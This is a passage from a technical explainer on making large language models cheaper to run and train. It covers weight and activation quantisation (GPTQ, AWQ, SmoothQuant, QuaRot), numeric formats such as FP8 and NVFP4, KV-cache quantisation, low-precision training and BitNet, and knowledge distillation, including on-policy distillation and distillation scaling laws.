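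An earlier version of the method chose the best weight to round next in each row of the matrix, which was too slow for large models. Frantar and colleagues found that the order makes little difference in large layers, so GPTQ takes the columns in a fixed order, as SparseGPT does. It works through 128 columns at a time and updates the rest of the matrix only after each block, because updating the whole matrix after every column would leave the GPU idle while data moved to and from memory. Rounding errors also built up in the inverse matrices and ruined some layers in models with more than a few billion weights. GPTQ avoids this by computing what it needs from those matrices in advance with a stable technique called Cholesky decomposition. With 128 text samples of 2,048 tokens each, it quantised OPT-175B in about four hours on one GPU.

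At 4 bits, GPTQ raised OPT-175B's perplexity only from 8.34 to 8.37, while nearest rounding raised it to 10.54, worse than the unquantised OPT-13B. At 3 bits, nearest rounding made the model unusable, with a perplexity of about 7,300, while GPTQ reached 8.68, or 8.45 when it quantised weights in groups of 128. Perplexity rose more in smaller models. For example, OPT-6.7B went from 10.86 to 14.86 at 3 bits. The 3-bit OPT-175B fitted on one A100 GPU instead of five and generated text for a single user 3.25 times as fast. Frantar and colleagues attribute the speedup to reduced memory traffic.

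*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) started from the observation behind Wanda, that a weight matters more if it multiplies large inputs. Rounding OPT-6.7B's weights to the nearest 3-bit value raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1 percent of channels with the largest activations at 16 bits reduced the perplexity to 11.39, while keeping the 1 percent with the largest weights reduced it only to 22.37.

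A matrix with two precisions is awkward for a GPU, so AWQ protects the important channels by rescaling them. It multiplies a channel's weights by a factor c greater than 1 and divides the matching input by c, which leaves the product unchanged. The rounding error in the weight stays about the same size but is multiplied by a smaller input. In the first example above, 0.12 rounded to 0.143. With c = 2, the weight becomes 0.24, which rounds to 0.214, and halving the input makes this equivalent to a weight of 0.107. The error drops from 0.023 to 0.013.

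Too large a factor reduces accuracy, because the enlarged weights become the largest in their groups and make the quantisation step coarser for the other weights. Scaling the top 1 percent of channels by 2 gave a perplexity of 11.92, while scaling by 4 gave 12.36. AWQ sets each channel's factor to its average activation size raised to a power between 0 and 1, and searches for the power that gives the lowest error in the layer's output. This gave a perplexity of 11.39 on OPT-6.7B, as good as keeping 1 percent of channels at 16 bits. Lin and colleagues argue that AWQ is also less likely than GPTQ to overfit the sample text, because it uses only average activation sizes.

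Neither AWQ nor GPTQ is better in general. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, Li and colleagues found AWQ 5.1 points more accurate than GPTQ at 4 bits but 12.3 points less accurate at 3 bits. Both methods work on one layer at a time, so they don't account for errors that build up across layers. When Li and colleagues compared 44 pairs of quantised models, the model with the lower layer-wise error was more accurate in 73 percent of pairs, and the model with the lower KL divergence from the original was more accurate in 82 percent. Developers mostly find a good combination by trial and error, and AI agents have started to take over this work.

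### Outliers in the activations

Rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits worked on small language models but failed on larger ones. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) measured this in *LLM.int8()*, using one scaling factor for each matrix. Perplexity rose from 14.43 to 15.11 in a model with 2.7 billion weights, and from 12.45 to 19.08 in one with 13 billion, so the larger model was then worse than the smaller one.

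They traced the failure to the same oversized activations that make magnitude pruning go wrong. These outliers appeared in only some layers of small models, but in every layer once models reached about 6.7 billion weights. At that size a single text produced about 150,000 outliers, concentrated in 6 channels. The model depended heavily on those channels. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, while removing the same number of random channels raised it by about 0.1 percent.

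LLM.int8() multiplies any channel containing a value above 6 in 16 bits, and the remaining 99.9 percent of values in 8 bits. This brought the 13-billion-weight model's perplexity back to 12.45 and roughly halved the memory the model needed. But the split complicates the computation, and Frantar and colleagues report that models quantised this way run no faster than at 16 bits.

Because the outliers stay in the same channels, a separate scale for each channel would also contain them. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, simulated this on OPT-66B and got an average accuracy of 69.4 percent, compared with 69.5 for the original model and 32.9 with a separate scale for each token. But GPUs can't use channel scales efficiently. Each output is a sum over channels, Σ X_ik W_kj, where i is the token, k the channel and j the output. The scale for token i is the same in every term, so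 the GPU can apply it after the sum. The scale for channel k is different in every term, so applying it would interrupt the fast integer arithmetic.

SmoothQuant gets around this by building the channel scales into the weights beforehand. It divides the inputs in channel j by

c_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α)

and multiplies the matching weights by the same number. With α at 0.5, a channel with inputs up to 100 and weights up to 1 has a factor of 10, so its inputs and weights both end up reaching 10. A channel in which both go up to 1 stays as it is. The largest inputs are now 10 times the ordinary ones instead of 100 times, which 8 bits can handle. The division usually adds no work at run time, because software can merge it into the previous layer. Xiao and colleagues measured speedups of up to 1.56 times over 16 bits, with half the memory and negligible loss of accuracy.

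The method fails at 4 bits, partly because it moves some of each outlier into the weights, where rounding to 4 bits causes larger errors. *Rotated Runtime Smooth* (2024) also finds outliers that appear for only some tokens. These increase the channel's factor, and dividing by it makes the channel's ordinary values so small that rounding distorts them.

### Rotating the outliers away

A rotation spreads an outlier over all the channels. If Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that QQᵀ is the identity, then XW = (XQ)(QᵀW), so a layer can use rotated inputs and weights and still give the same output. *DFRot* (2024) traces the use of rotation in quantisation to QuIP, a method for quantising weights. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) extended it to activations and the KV cache.

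QuaRot uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. Multiplying a list of d numbers by such a matrix replaces each number with a sum of all of them, some with their signs flipped, divided by √d. If a list of 4,096 numbers of about size 1 contains one outlier of 100, the outlier contributes only 100/√4,096, or about 1.6, to each number after this rotation. The largest value falls from 100 to about 5, and the 4-bit step falls from 14 to 0.7. The effect relies on long lists. Rotating the four weights in the earlier example, with the outlier of 8.0, would not reduce the error.

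Most of these rotations add no computation at run time. Before each block of layers, the model divides every token's list of numbers by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. Software can therefore build the rotation into the weights of one block and its reverse into the weights of the next. A few rotations inside the blocks can't be merged into the weights because other operations come between the rotations and the weights. The GPU has to compute these at run time, but the regular structure of Hadamard matrices cuts the work from d² operations to about d log₂ d.

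With 4-bit weights, activations and KV cache, LLaMA-2-70B processed prompts up to 3.33 times as fast and used 3.89 times less memory during decode. It kept 99 percent of its benchmark accuracy, but its perplexity rose by up to 0.47 from about 3.3. That rise is an 11 percent increase in loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Halving the number of weights in a model increases loss by less than half as much in the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, so quantisation probably damaged the model more than the accuracy figure suggests.

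Some rotations work much better than others. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 100 random ones on LLaMA-2-7B, with 4-bit weights and activations, and the best beat the worst by 13 points of accuracy. Random Hadamard matrices did better on average but still varied by 6 points. SpinQuant instead trains the rotation to lower the quantised model's loss, using an update rule that keeps the matrix orthogonal. Training the rotation took about half an hour for LLaMA-3-8B. With everything in 4 bits, LLaMA-2-7B then averaged 64.0 percent on eight benchmarks, compared with 66.9 for the original and about 39 with SmoothQuant.

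Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025) combined rotation and rescaling in *SmoothRot*, narrowing the remaining gap to the 16-bit model by roughly 10 to 30 percent. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) shows that outliers still occur in DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, and argues that the rescaling they cause is essential for training transformers.

### INT4, FP8 and NVFP4

INT4, the integer format in the examples above, has evenly spaced values. Floating-point formats divide their bits between a sign, an exponent and a mantissa (the digits of the number). Their values are close together near zero and further apart towards the ends, which suits weights because most of them are small. The most common form of FP8 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits (E4M3) and reaches ±448. A 4-bit floating-point number (E2M1) can only be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, so it needs scales that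 closely fit the values being quantised.

Two 4-bit formats use these values with different scales. MXFP4, an open standard, has one scale for every 32 values, and the scale has to be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 has an FP8 scale for every 16 values and one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix. If the largest value in a group is 6.5, dividing by 1.083 would bring it to 6. The nearest scales MXFP4 allows are 1, which would cut the value to 6, and 2, which turns it into 3.25 and leaves the codes for 4 and 6 unused. NVFP4 allows 1.125, which gives 5.8.

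| Format | Scales | Bits per weight, with scales | 70-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | One per block of 128 × 128 | 8.00 | 70 GB |
| NVFP4 | 8 bits per 16 weights | 4.50 | 39.4 GB |
| MXFP4 | 8 bits per 32 weights | 4.25 | 37.2 GB |
| INT4 | 16-bit scale and 4-bit zero point per 128 weights | 4.16 | 36.4 GB |

INT4 is the smallest, but NVFP4 can also speed up arithmetic on the latest chips. According to NVIDIA's paper *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Blackwell tensor cores run both 4-bit floating-point formats at four times the 16-bit rate on the GB200 chip and six times on the GB300. FP8 runs at twice the 16-bit rate on both chips.

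Keeping a model's full quality with 4-bit weights and activations is still difficult. Li and colleagues tested two versions of GLM-5.3-Flash, a 320-billion-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, that were quantised this way in the NVFP4 format. NVIDIA's version kept 96.9 percent of the FP8 model's accuracy, and Red Hat AI's kept 96.3 percent. *EfficientLLM*, a comparison of efficiency methods on models of up to 72 billion weights, recommends FP8 as the default for large services and INT4 for larger models when hardware is scarce.

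### Quantising the KV cache

Operators can also round the keys and values in the KV cache. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the cache, which saves about 21.5 GB for Llama 3 70B on a text of 128K tokens. Keys have outliers too. QuaRot handles them by rotating the keys and queries by the same matrix, which leaves their products in the attention step unchanged. Ashkboos and colleagues describe methods that store the cache in as few as 3 bits (KVQuant) or 2 (KIVI), but need extra steps, such as keeping some outliers at higher precision.

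*Smaller, faster, safer*, published by the network company Cloudflare in August 2026, uses measurements from Cloudflare's own AI service to compare 16-bit and FP8 caches for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, during decode on H200 GPUs. The FP8 cache doubled the text that fitted in memory, from about 686,000 tokens to 1.37 million. It also made each request slightly slower, because the GPU has to convert the values as it reads them, and a single user's speed fell from 137 tokens per second to 125.

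The gain came from serving more users at once. The 16-bit cache had room for only 32 simultaneous requests, and total output was 1,558 tokens per second. With FP8, the same hardware handled 64 requests and produced 2,192 tokens per second, 41 percent more. Cloudflare estimates that this cut the cost per token by about 30 percent. Most benchmark scores moved by a fraction of a point in either direction. The largest drop was on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, from 80.29 to 79.29 percent.

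### GLM-5.2 in 8 bits and in 4

Cloudflare also converted the weights of GLM-5.2, another Z.ai model, from FP8 to INT4. The model shrank from 705 GB to 421 GB. Exactly half would be about 353 GB, and the rest presumably consists of scales and layers left at higher precision. Across eight GPUs, the weights took up about 52 GB on each instead of 88, which left room for a cache of 1.18 million tokens. Decode speeds in tokens per second, for all users together, were as follows:

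| Simultaneous requests | FP8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 92 |
| 8 | 425 | 513 |
| 16 | 683 | 825 |
| 32 | 994 | 1,267 |
| 64 | 1,672 | 1,933 |

A single user got text about one and a half times as fast, but the total speed for 64 simultaneous users rose only 16 percent, because reading the weights takes a smaller share of the time in large batches. Prefill slowed from 10,160 to 8,660 tokens per second because the GPUs had to expand the INT4 weights before multiplying. Cloudflare runs prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, so it uses FP8 weights for prefill and INT4 weights for decode.

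Cloudflare calls the two versions "indistinguishable" in quality. INT4 scored lower on seven of the nine measures, higher on one and the same on one, but the drops were small. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, the score fell from 94.39 to 93.56 percent, or about 11 questions out of 1,319, which could be chance. On MMLU-Pro it fell from 80.80 to 80.47. The published tests of the INT4 weights are mostly multiple-choice questions and short mathematics problems. They include no named coding benchmark and no long tasks, where a small early error can spoil later steps. Cloudflare sells the service, so its claim of "no loss in accuracy" needs an outside check on coding and long tasks.

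### Training in low precision

Training needs more precision than running a model, because each update changes the weights very little. If a weight is stored in steps of 0.071, rounding will almost always erase an update of 0.001. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights, usually in 32 bits, and apply the updates to that. They round a fresh copy to fewer bits for the matrix multiplications. This speeds up the arithmetic but saves less memory than quantising a finished model does.

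DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed in December 2024 that FP8 training works at large scale. Its V3 model has 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with most matrix multiplications in FP8. To limit the effect of outliers, DeepSeek gave each group of 128 consecutive activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scale. The GPUs' tensor cores added up FP8 products too imprecisely, so the software regularly moved partial sums into 32-bit registers. In DeepSeek's trials on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training. By September 2025, NVIDIA was describing FP8 training as widely adopted.

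NVIDIA then tried 4 bits. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, its researchers trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. Training failed if every linear layer (the ones that do the large matrix multiplications) ran in 4 bits, so they kept about 16 percent of these layers at 16 bits, mostly near the end of the network. They also made three changes to the rounding:

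- They gave the weights one scale per 16 × 16 square. The backward pass uses each weight matrix on its side, so scales for groups within a row would round the same weight differently in the two passes, and the gradient would belong to a slightly different network.
- They applied small Hadamard rotations when computing the gradients of the weights, to spread out outliers.
- They rounded gradients at random. A value of 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise, so it is right on average. Nearest rounding would always give 2, and such errors can add up over many steps.

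Leaving out any one of these made the loss worse. With all of them, the loss stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 run's for most of training, then ended slightly over 1.5 percent higher. By a rough yardstick from Kaplan and colleagues, that final gap is like the effect of training a model with about a fifth fewer weights. Most benchmark scores were close to those of the FP8 run, such as 62.58 percent against 62.62 on MMLU-Pro. Coding scores differed more, at 56.67 against 59.52, which the researchers suspect is noise. Switching to 16 bits for the last part of training narrowed the gap in loss.

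The NVIDIA paper does not measure how much time this saved. The 4-bit arithmetic is two to three times as fast as FP8, but the layers kept at 16 bits run at half the FP8 speed. If those layers do 16 percent of the work and the FP8 run uses FP8 throughout, the linear layers would run about 1.35 times as fast on a GB200 and 1.7 times as fast on a GB300. Attention also stays at higher precision, so the speedup for a full training run would be smaller. It is also uncertain whether the recipe carries over to the largest models. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several such recipes, but only on medium-sized models, and leaves larger production runs as an open question.

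Microsoft's BitNet goes much further. In the version published in February 2024, every weight in the large matrices is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, which amounts to about 1.58 bits per weight. The scale is the average absolute weight, which for (0.12, −0.50, 0.31, 0.02) is 0.2375. Dividing by it and rounding to the nearest of the three values gives the codes 1, −1, 1 and 0. Multiplying by such a code needs only an addition, a subtraction or nothing, though current GPUs have no special circuits for it. The network uses the rounded weights from the start of training, so it can adapt to them. BitNet models need less hardware to run but not to train, because training still updates a high-precision master copy of the weights.

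The Microsoft researchers reported that at 3 billion weights, BitNet matched a 16-bit model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. In 2025 they released a version with 2 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens. Both models are small by current standards. Frantar and colleagues had also rounded OPT-175B's weights to three values after training. Its perplexity rose only from 8.34 to 9.20, but this required a separate scale for every 8 weights, and the scales took more bits than the weights.

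DeepSeek-V4 is the clearest case among large models released in 2026 of a developer training for low precision. DeepSeek (2026) released it on 24 April in two sizes, Pro and Flash, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion weights. Both are mixtures of experts, and their expert weights are stored in 4-bit floating point. DeepSeek trained the experts with this rounding in place, as in BitNet, so users don't need to quantise them afterwards. If nearly all the weights are in the experts, as is usual in this design, the Pro model takes up roughly 0.85 TB instead of the 3.2 TB it would need at 16 bits. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving program SGLang, offers FP8 support for training V4 further by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers.

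## Training a small model to imitate a large one

Distillation trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an already trained network, the teacher, whereas pruning and quantisation start from the trained network's own weights. The student can have any size and design, so distillation can save much more than the factor of two to four possible with pruning or 4-bit weights. But the developer has to train the student and run the teacher on the training data.

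### What the wrong answers teach

An ordinary training example gives only the right answer, but a trained network also assigns a probability to every wrong one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a picture of a BMW, which a good classifier considers very unlikely to be a garbage truck, but still many times more likely to be a garbage truck than a carrot. A small model trained to match these probabilities learns which things resemble each other.

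In 2006, before the method was called distillation, Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil trained one small model to copy an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. The small model learns to match the large model's logits, the raw scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. Matching the probabilities directly works poorly when the large model is very confident. For example, it might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the same chances in reverse. That difference reflects the shapes of the two digits, but it hardly affects the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, because both probabilities are so close to zero.

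Hinton and his co-authors made the small probabilities larger by adding a temperature, T, to the formula that converts the logits z into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose a teacher's logits for three classes are 5, 3 and 0. At T = 1, the normal setting, the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. At T = 4 they are 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. The order is the same, but the third class now has enough probability to influence the student.

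The student trains on a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − λ) × CE(y, q at T = 1) + λ × T² × CE(p at T, q at T).

Here y is the right answer, p the teacher's probabilities, q the student's, and λ a weight between 0 and 1. CE(p, q) is the cross-entropy, −Σ p_i log q_i. For a fixed teacher, minimising the second term is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between teacher and student. Raising the temperature T shrinks the second term's gradients roughly in proportion to 1/T², so the factor T² keeps the two terms in balance.

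Raising the temperature T can strengthen the correction a student receives. Suppose the teacher's logits are 5, 3 and 0, and the student's are 5, 3 and −3. The gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, divided by T. At T = 1, the third probability is off by only 0.0056, so the student gets almost no correction. At T = 4, it is off by 0.074, and multiplying the loss by T² brings the size of the gradient to 0.29, about 50 times as large as at T = 1. At very high temperatures, the gradient becomes proportional to the difference between the student's and teacher's logits, so the earlier logit-matching method is a special case.

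Very high temperatures aren't always best, since the lowest logits may be mostly noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, students with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while students with only 30 did best between 2.5 and 4.

The large MNIST network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the right answers alone, and 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against 3s, it recognised 98.6 percent of those in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability of a 3 that the large network gave for images of other digits.

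A speech-recognition experiment shows how much information a teacher's probabilities can carry. A model trained on all the data classified 58.9 percent of sound frames correctly. Trained on 3 percent of the data, the same model reached 44.5 percent when it learned from the right answers and 57.0 percent when it learned from the teacher's probabilities. But the teacher had trained on all the data, so the experiment doesn't show that 3 percent is enough on its own.

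### Matching token probabilities or copying text

For a language model, the classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the teacher assigns each one a probability at every position in a text. Human text contains only one continuation at each point, even where several would be equally good. Matching the teacher's probabilities corrects for this noise, because the student learns from all the plausible continuations at once.

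Storing the large model's probabilities takes a lot of space. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a two-byte probability for each takes up about 256 kB per position, or 256,000 TB for a trillion tokens of training text. Developers therefore compute the probabilities during training or store only the largest ones. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps 32 per position. At two bytes for each probability and four for its token number, a trillion tokens would need about 192 TB.

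Another method is to let the teacher write answers and fine-tune the student on them as ordinary text. This helps when existing text contains few examples of what the student should do, such as long solutions with every step written out. It doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, and the two models can divide text into tokens differently. With enough samples, the objective is the same as matching the probabilities, because the teacher writes each token about as often as its probability implies. But the student can learn the teacher's confident style without its accuracy, or traits that nobody meant to pass on.

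DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is the best-known teacher of this kind. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on about 800,000 samples that it had mostly generated with R1. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the 7-billion-weight student scored 55.5 percent and the 14-billion-weight student scored 69.7 percent. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with reinforcement learning and no teacher. That model scored 47.0 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled version.

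Other tests show larger losses. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes scores for both R1 and its 70-billion-weight student:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 56.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.3 | 54.5 |
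| AIME 2024 in 55 languages | 73.5 | 29.3 |

The student came within three points of its teacher on MATH-500, where both scored near the top. On translated AIME problems, it scored less than half as high as the teacher. A developer who tested the student only in English would have missed most of this gap.

The hardware saving also depends on the student's size. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token, so the dense 70-billion-weight student needs nearly twice as much arithmetic per token. But at 16 bits per weight, that student takes up 140 GB of memory, compared with 1.34 TB for R1. The 7-billion-weight student needs about a fifth of R1's arithmetic and a hundredth of its memory.

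### On-policy distillation

A student that learns only from the teacher's text is never trained on its own mistakes. When it writes an answer itself, it may make an error that the teacher wouldn't, and then has to continue from a text unlike anything in its training data, which makes further errors more likely. If each token had a 0.1 percent chance of taking the answer outside the kind of text the student was trained on, 37 percent of its answers would still resemble that text after 1,000 tokens, and almost none would after 10,000.

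On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher grade every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post of October 2025 by Kevin Lu, describes a simple version. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and computes the probability it would have given each token. The reward for a token x is

log p(x) − log q(x),

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. The student then adjusts its weights to make tokens with low rewards less likely.

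In one of the post's examples, the student answers a question about ice cubes in a frying pan with pure arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The teacher gives low scores to the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. It doesn't penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer is easy to predict from the reasoning before it.

The reward, averaged over the student's own text, is minus the reverse KL divergence, Σ q log(q/p), which swaps the two models' places in the ordinary KL divergence. The swap matters when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives two good tokens a probability of 0.495 each and a bad one 0.01. Student A gives one good token 0.98 and each of the others 0.01. Student B gives each good token 0.33 and the bad one 0.34. Student B has the lower ordinary KL divergence, 0.37 against 1.59 for A, even though it writes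 the bad token about a third of the time. The reverse divergence is 0.63 for A and 0.93 for B, so training on it favours the student that almost always writes one good token.

Grading an answer is faster than writing it, because the teacher reads the finished answer in one pass, much like prefill, while the student has to write it token by token. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, a training step took 868 seconds with one 4-billion-weight teacher, and only 1,043 seconds with three grading models, one of them twice as large.

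This approach only works if the student already writes text that the teacher can usefully grade, so developers usually train the student on text written by a teacher first. Qwen3's smaller models went through both stages, as did the small models in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family that also handles images. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) follows the same order to train a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model with a 30-billion-weight teacher. The student first learns from 20,000 solutions by a teacher, then writes four answers to each of 50,000 other prompts.

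### The cost compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, but it usually gives one score for the whole answer. A 5,000-token solution with one mistake is marked wrong, and the score doesn't show where the mistake is. A teacher model that grades every token gives far more feedback per answer.

The Qwen team compared the two methods on an 8-billion-weight model that had already trained on teacher-written text:

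| Further training | GPU-hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4 | 63.3 |

Distillation gave better scores with a tenth of the GPU-hours. But those 1,800 hours can't include training the teacher, which had at least 32 billion weights and had itself gone through reinforcement learning. The Qwen team needed large models anyway and used them to teach six smaller ones, so most of the saving was real in this case.

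Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar test on the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 base model. Fine-tuning on 400,000 teacher-written solutions brought it to 60 percent on AIME 2024, and on-policy distillation then raised it to 70 percent in about 150 steps. The lab estimates that reaching 70 percent with more teacher-written text would have taken 2 million solutions in total, and 9 to 30 times as much computation as the distillation. The lower figure applies if the solutions already exist, and the higher one includes the computation needed to write them. Nobody ran the 2-million-solution training, so the estimate relies on extending a trend line and could be too high or too low.

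The post also reports a much larger saving, of 50 to 100 times over reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up with its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, while the original run had taken 70. Each step also took less computation, because distillation works with shorter answers and smaller batches. But the reinforcement learning run had to come first, so the total computation was slightly higher than without distillation. The result suggests that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding a good strategy, and that teaching a known strategy to another model takes little.

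Distillation can also reuse training prompts. In another of the lab's tests, a student trained on 5,120 of its own answers to a single mathematics problem came close to its teacher's score on AIME. Models trained repeatedly on one problem with reinforcement learning often just memorise its final answer.

These results come mostly from mathematics, where the model writes each answer in one piece. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about a later paper on the method's failures, describes token-by-token grading as surprisingly brittle on long tasks. The 50- to 100-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to how much distillation would save for agents that work for hours.

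### When distillation beats ordinary training

The comparisons so far cover the last stages of training. It is less clear whether a developer should use a teacher for pretraining, the long first stage on general text. Google, NVIDIA and Apple had all reported that this produced better models, but another group had found that it made them worse. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) investigated the question at Apple in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, using teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's token probabilities, at a temperature of 1, which worked best in the researchers' tests.

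They fitted the student's loss with a formula of this form:

L_S = L_T + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ.

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses on real text, N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on how well the student would have done in ordinary training. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss. The formula predicted losses to within about 1 percent.

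Distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training when the student had a modest number of training tokens. With enough tokens, ordinary training caught up and usually did better. This is plausible because a student with unlimited text can learn everything its size allows, while an imperfect teacher adds errors of its own. Larger students need more tokens before ordinary training catches up.

The comparison changes again when it includes the teacher's cost. With the cost rules from the first section, distilling one student takes about

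6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T FLOP,

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The three terms are the student's training, the teacher's pass over the student's text, and the teacher's own training.

Suppose the 70-billion-weight example model teaches an 8-billion-weight student on 1 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, and running the teacher on those tokens takes 1.4 × 10²³, nearly three times as much. The same total computation would train the student without a teacher on 3.9 trillion tokens, so if the teacher already exists, the fair comparison is with a student trained that way. Training the teacher took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 130 times as much as training the student. Even if that computation were divided among ten students, each one's share would be 13 times what its own training took.

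Busbridge and colleagues found that when a teacher is trained for only one student, ordinary training of the student always gives a lower loss for the same total computation. Distillation can save computation if the teacher already exists, also serves users, or teaches several students. Developers can also run the teacher over the text once, store its probabilities, and use them to train several students.

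These results all come from models trained on one collection of English web text and judged mainly by loss. The researchers didn't test on-policy distillation. They also didn't train students on text the teacher wrote, and say they can't be sure the same rules hold there. The R1 students don't contradict these results, because R1 already existed and its students had already been pretrained.

### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

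In the same experiments, improving the teacher helped the student up to a point and then made it worse. In the formula, a better teacher lowers L_T but raises g, and eventually the increase in g is larger than the decrease in L_T. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

Busbridge and colleagues explain it with a simple mathematical model. To illustrate, suppose the task is to learn 16 independent patterns, each with a true strength of 1. Each network has limited capacity, so the squares of its strengths can add up to at most 4. A teacher that learns only 4 patterns can give each its full strength, while one that learns all 16 can give each a strength of only 0.5. The second teacher is still better overall. Its error, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps between its strengths and the true ones, is 2.0, compared with 3.46 for the first.

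A student that can represent only the first 4 patterns learns them at full strength from the weaker teacher, with an error of 3.46, but at half strength from the stronger one, with an error of 3.61. The stronger teacher uses some of its capacity for patterns that the student can't learn, so it represents the first 4 less well.

In experiments with small networks, students also got worse when the teacher stayed the same size but trained on more data, so a gap in size is not the only cause. The best model may therefore not be the best teacher, and a developer choosing among existing teachers has reason to try several. If the teacher also needs training, the best choice under the formula is one only slightly larger than the student, because running a large teacher on all the student's text takes a lot of computation.

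### Minitron

A student can start with some of its teacher's weights instead of random ones. In 2024, NVIDIA's Minitron project pruned the 15-billion-weight Nemotron-4 to 8 and 4 billion weights. The researchers ran a small sample of text through the model to find the heads, channels and layers that contributed least, removed them, and trained the remaining network to match the original's token probabilities. Each small model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than one trained from scratch and scored up to 16 percent higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

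For the whole family of three models, NVIDIA reported that Minitron reduced training compute by a factor of only 1.8, because the 15-billion-weight model still needs full training and accounts for most of the compute. Training all three models on the same number of tokens would take compute proportional to their combined size, 15 + 8 + 4 = 27 billion weights. With Minitron, the compute is proportional to 15 billion plus a small amount for the two students, and 27/15 is 1.8.

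Later that year, NVIDIA applied the method to models that other companies had released, so it didn't have to pretrain the teacher itself. It cut Mistral NeMo from 12 billion weights to 8 billion and retrained it on 380 billion tokens. The result scored 69.5 on MMLU, compared with 69.0 for its teacher and 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on 15 trillion tokens. The score fell when NVIDIA cut a larger share of the weights. It reduced Llama 3.1 8B to about 4 billion weights and retrained it on 94 billion tokens, and the best version scored 60.5.

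NVIDIA didn't have the original training data for these models, so it first fine-tuned the teachers on its own data, which takes extra computation. The scores also come from a single benchmark of mostly factual questions. Still, Minitron is the clearest case of distillation helping a model recover from heavy pruning. The pruned network keeps much of what the original learned, which probably explains why it needs so little retraining.

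### Distillation in 2026

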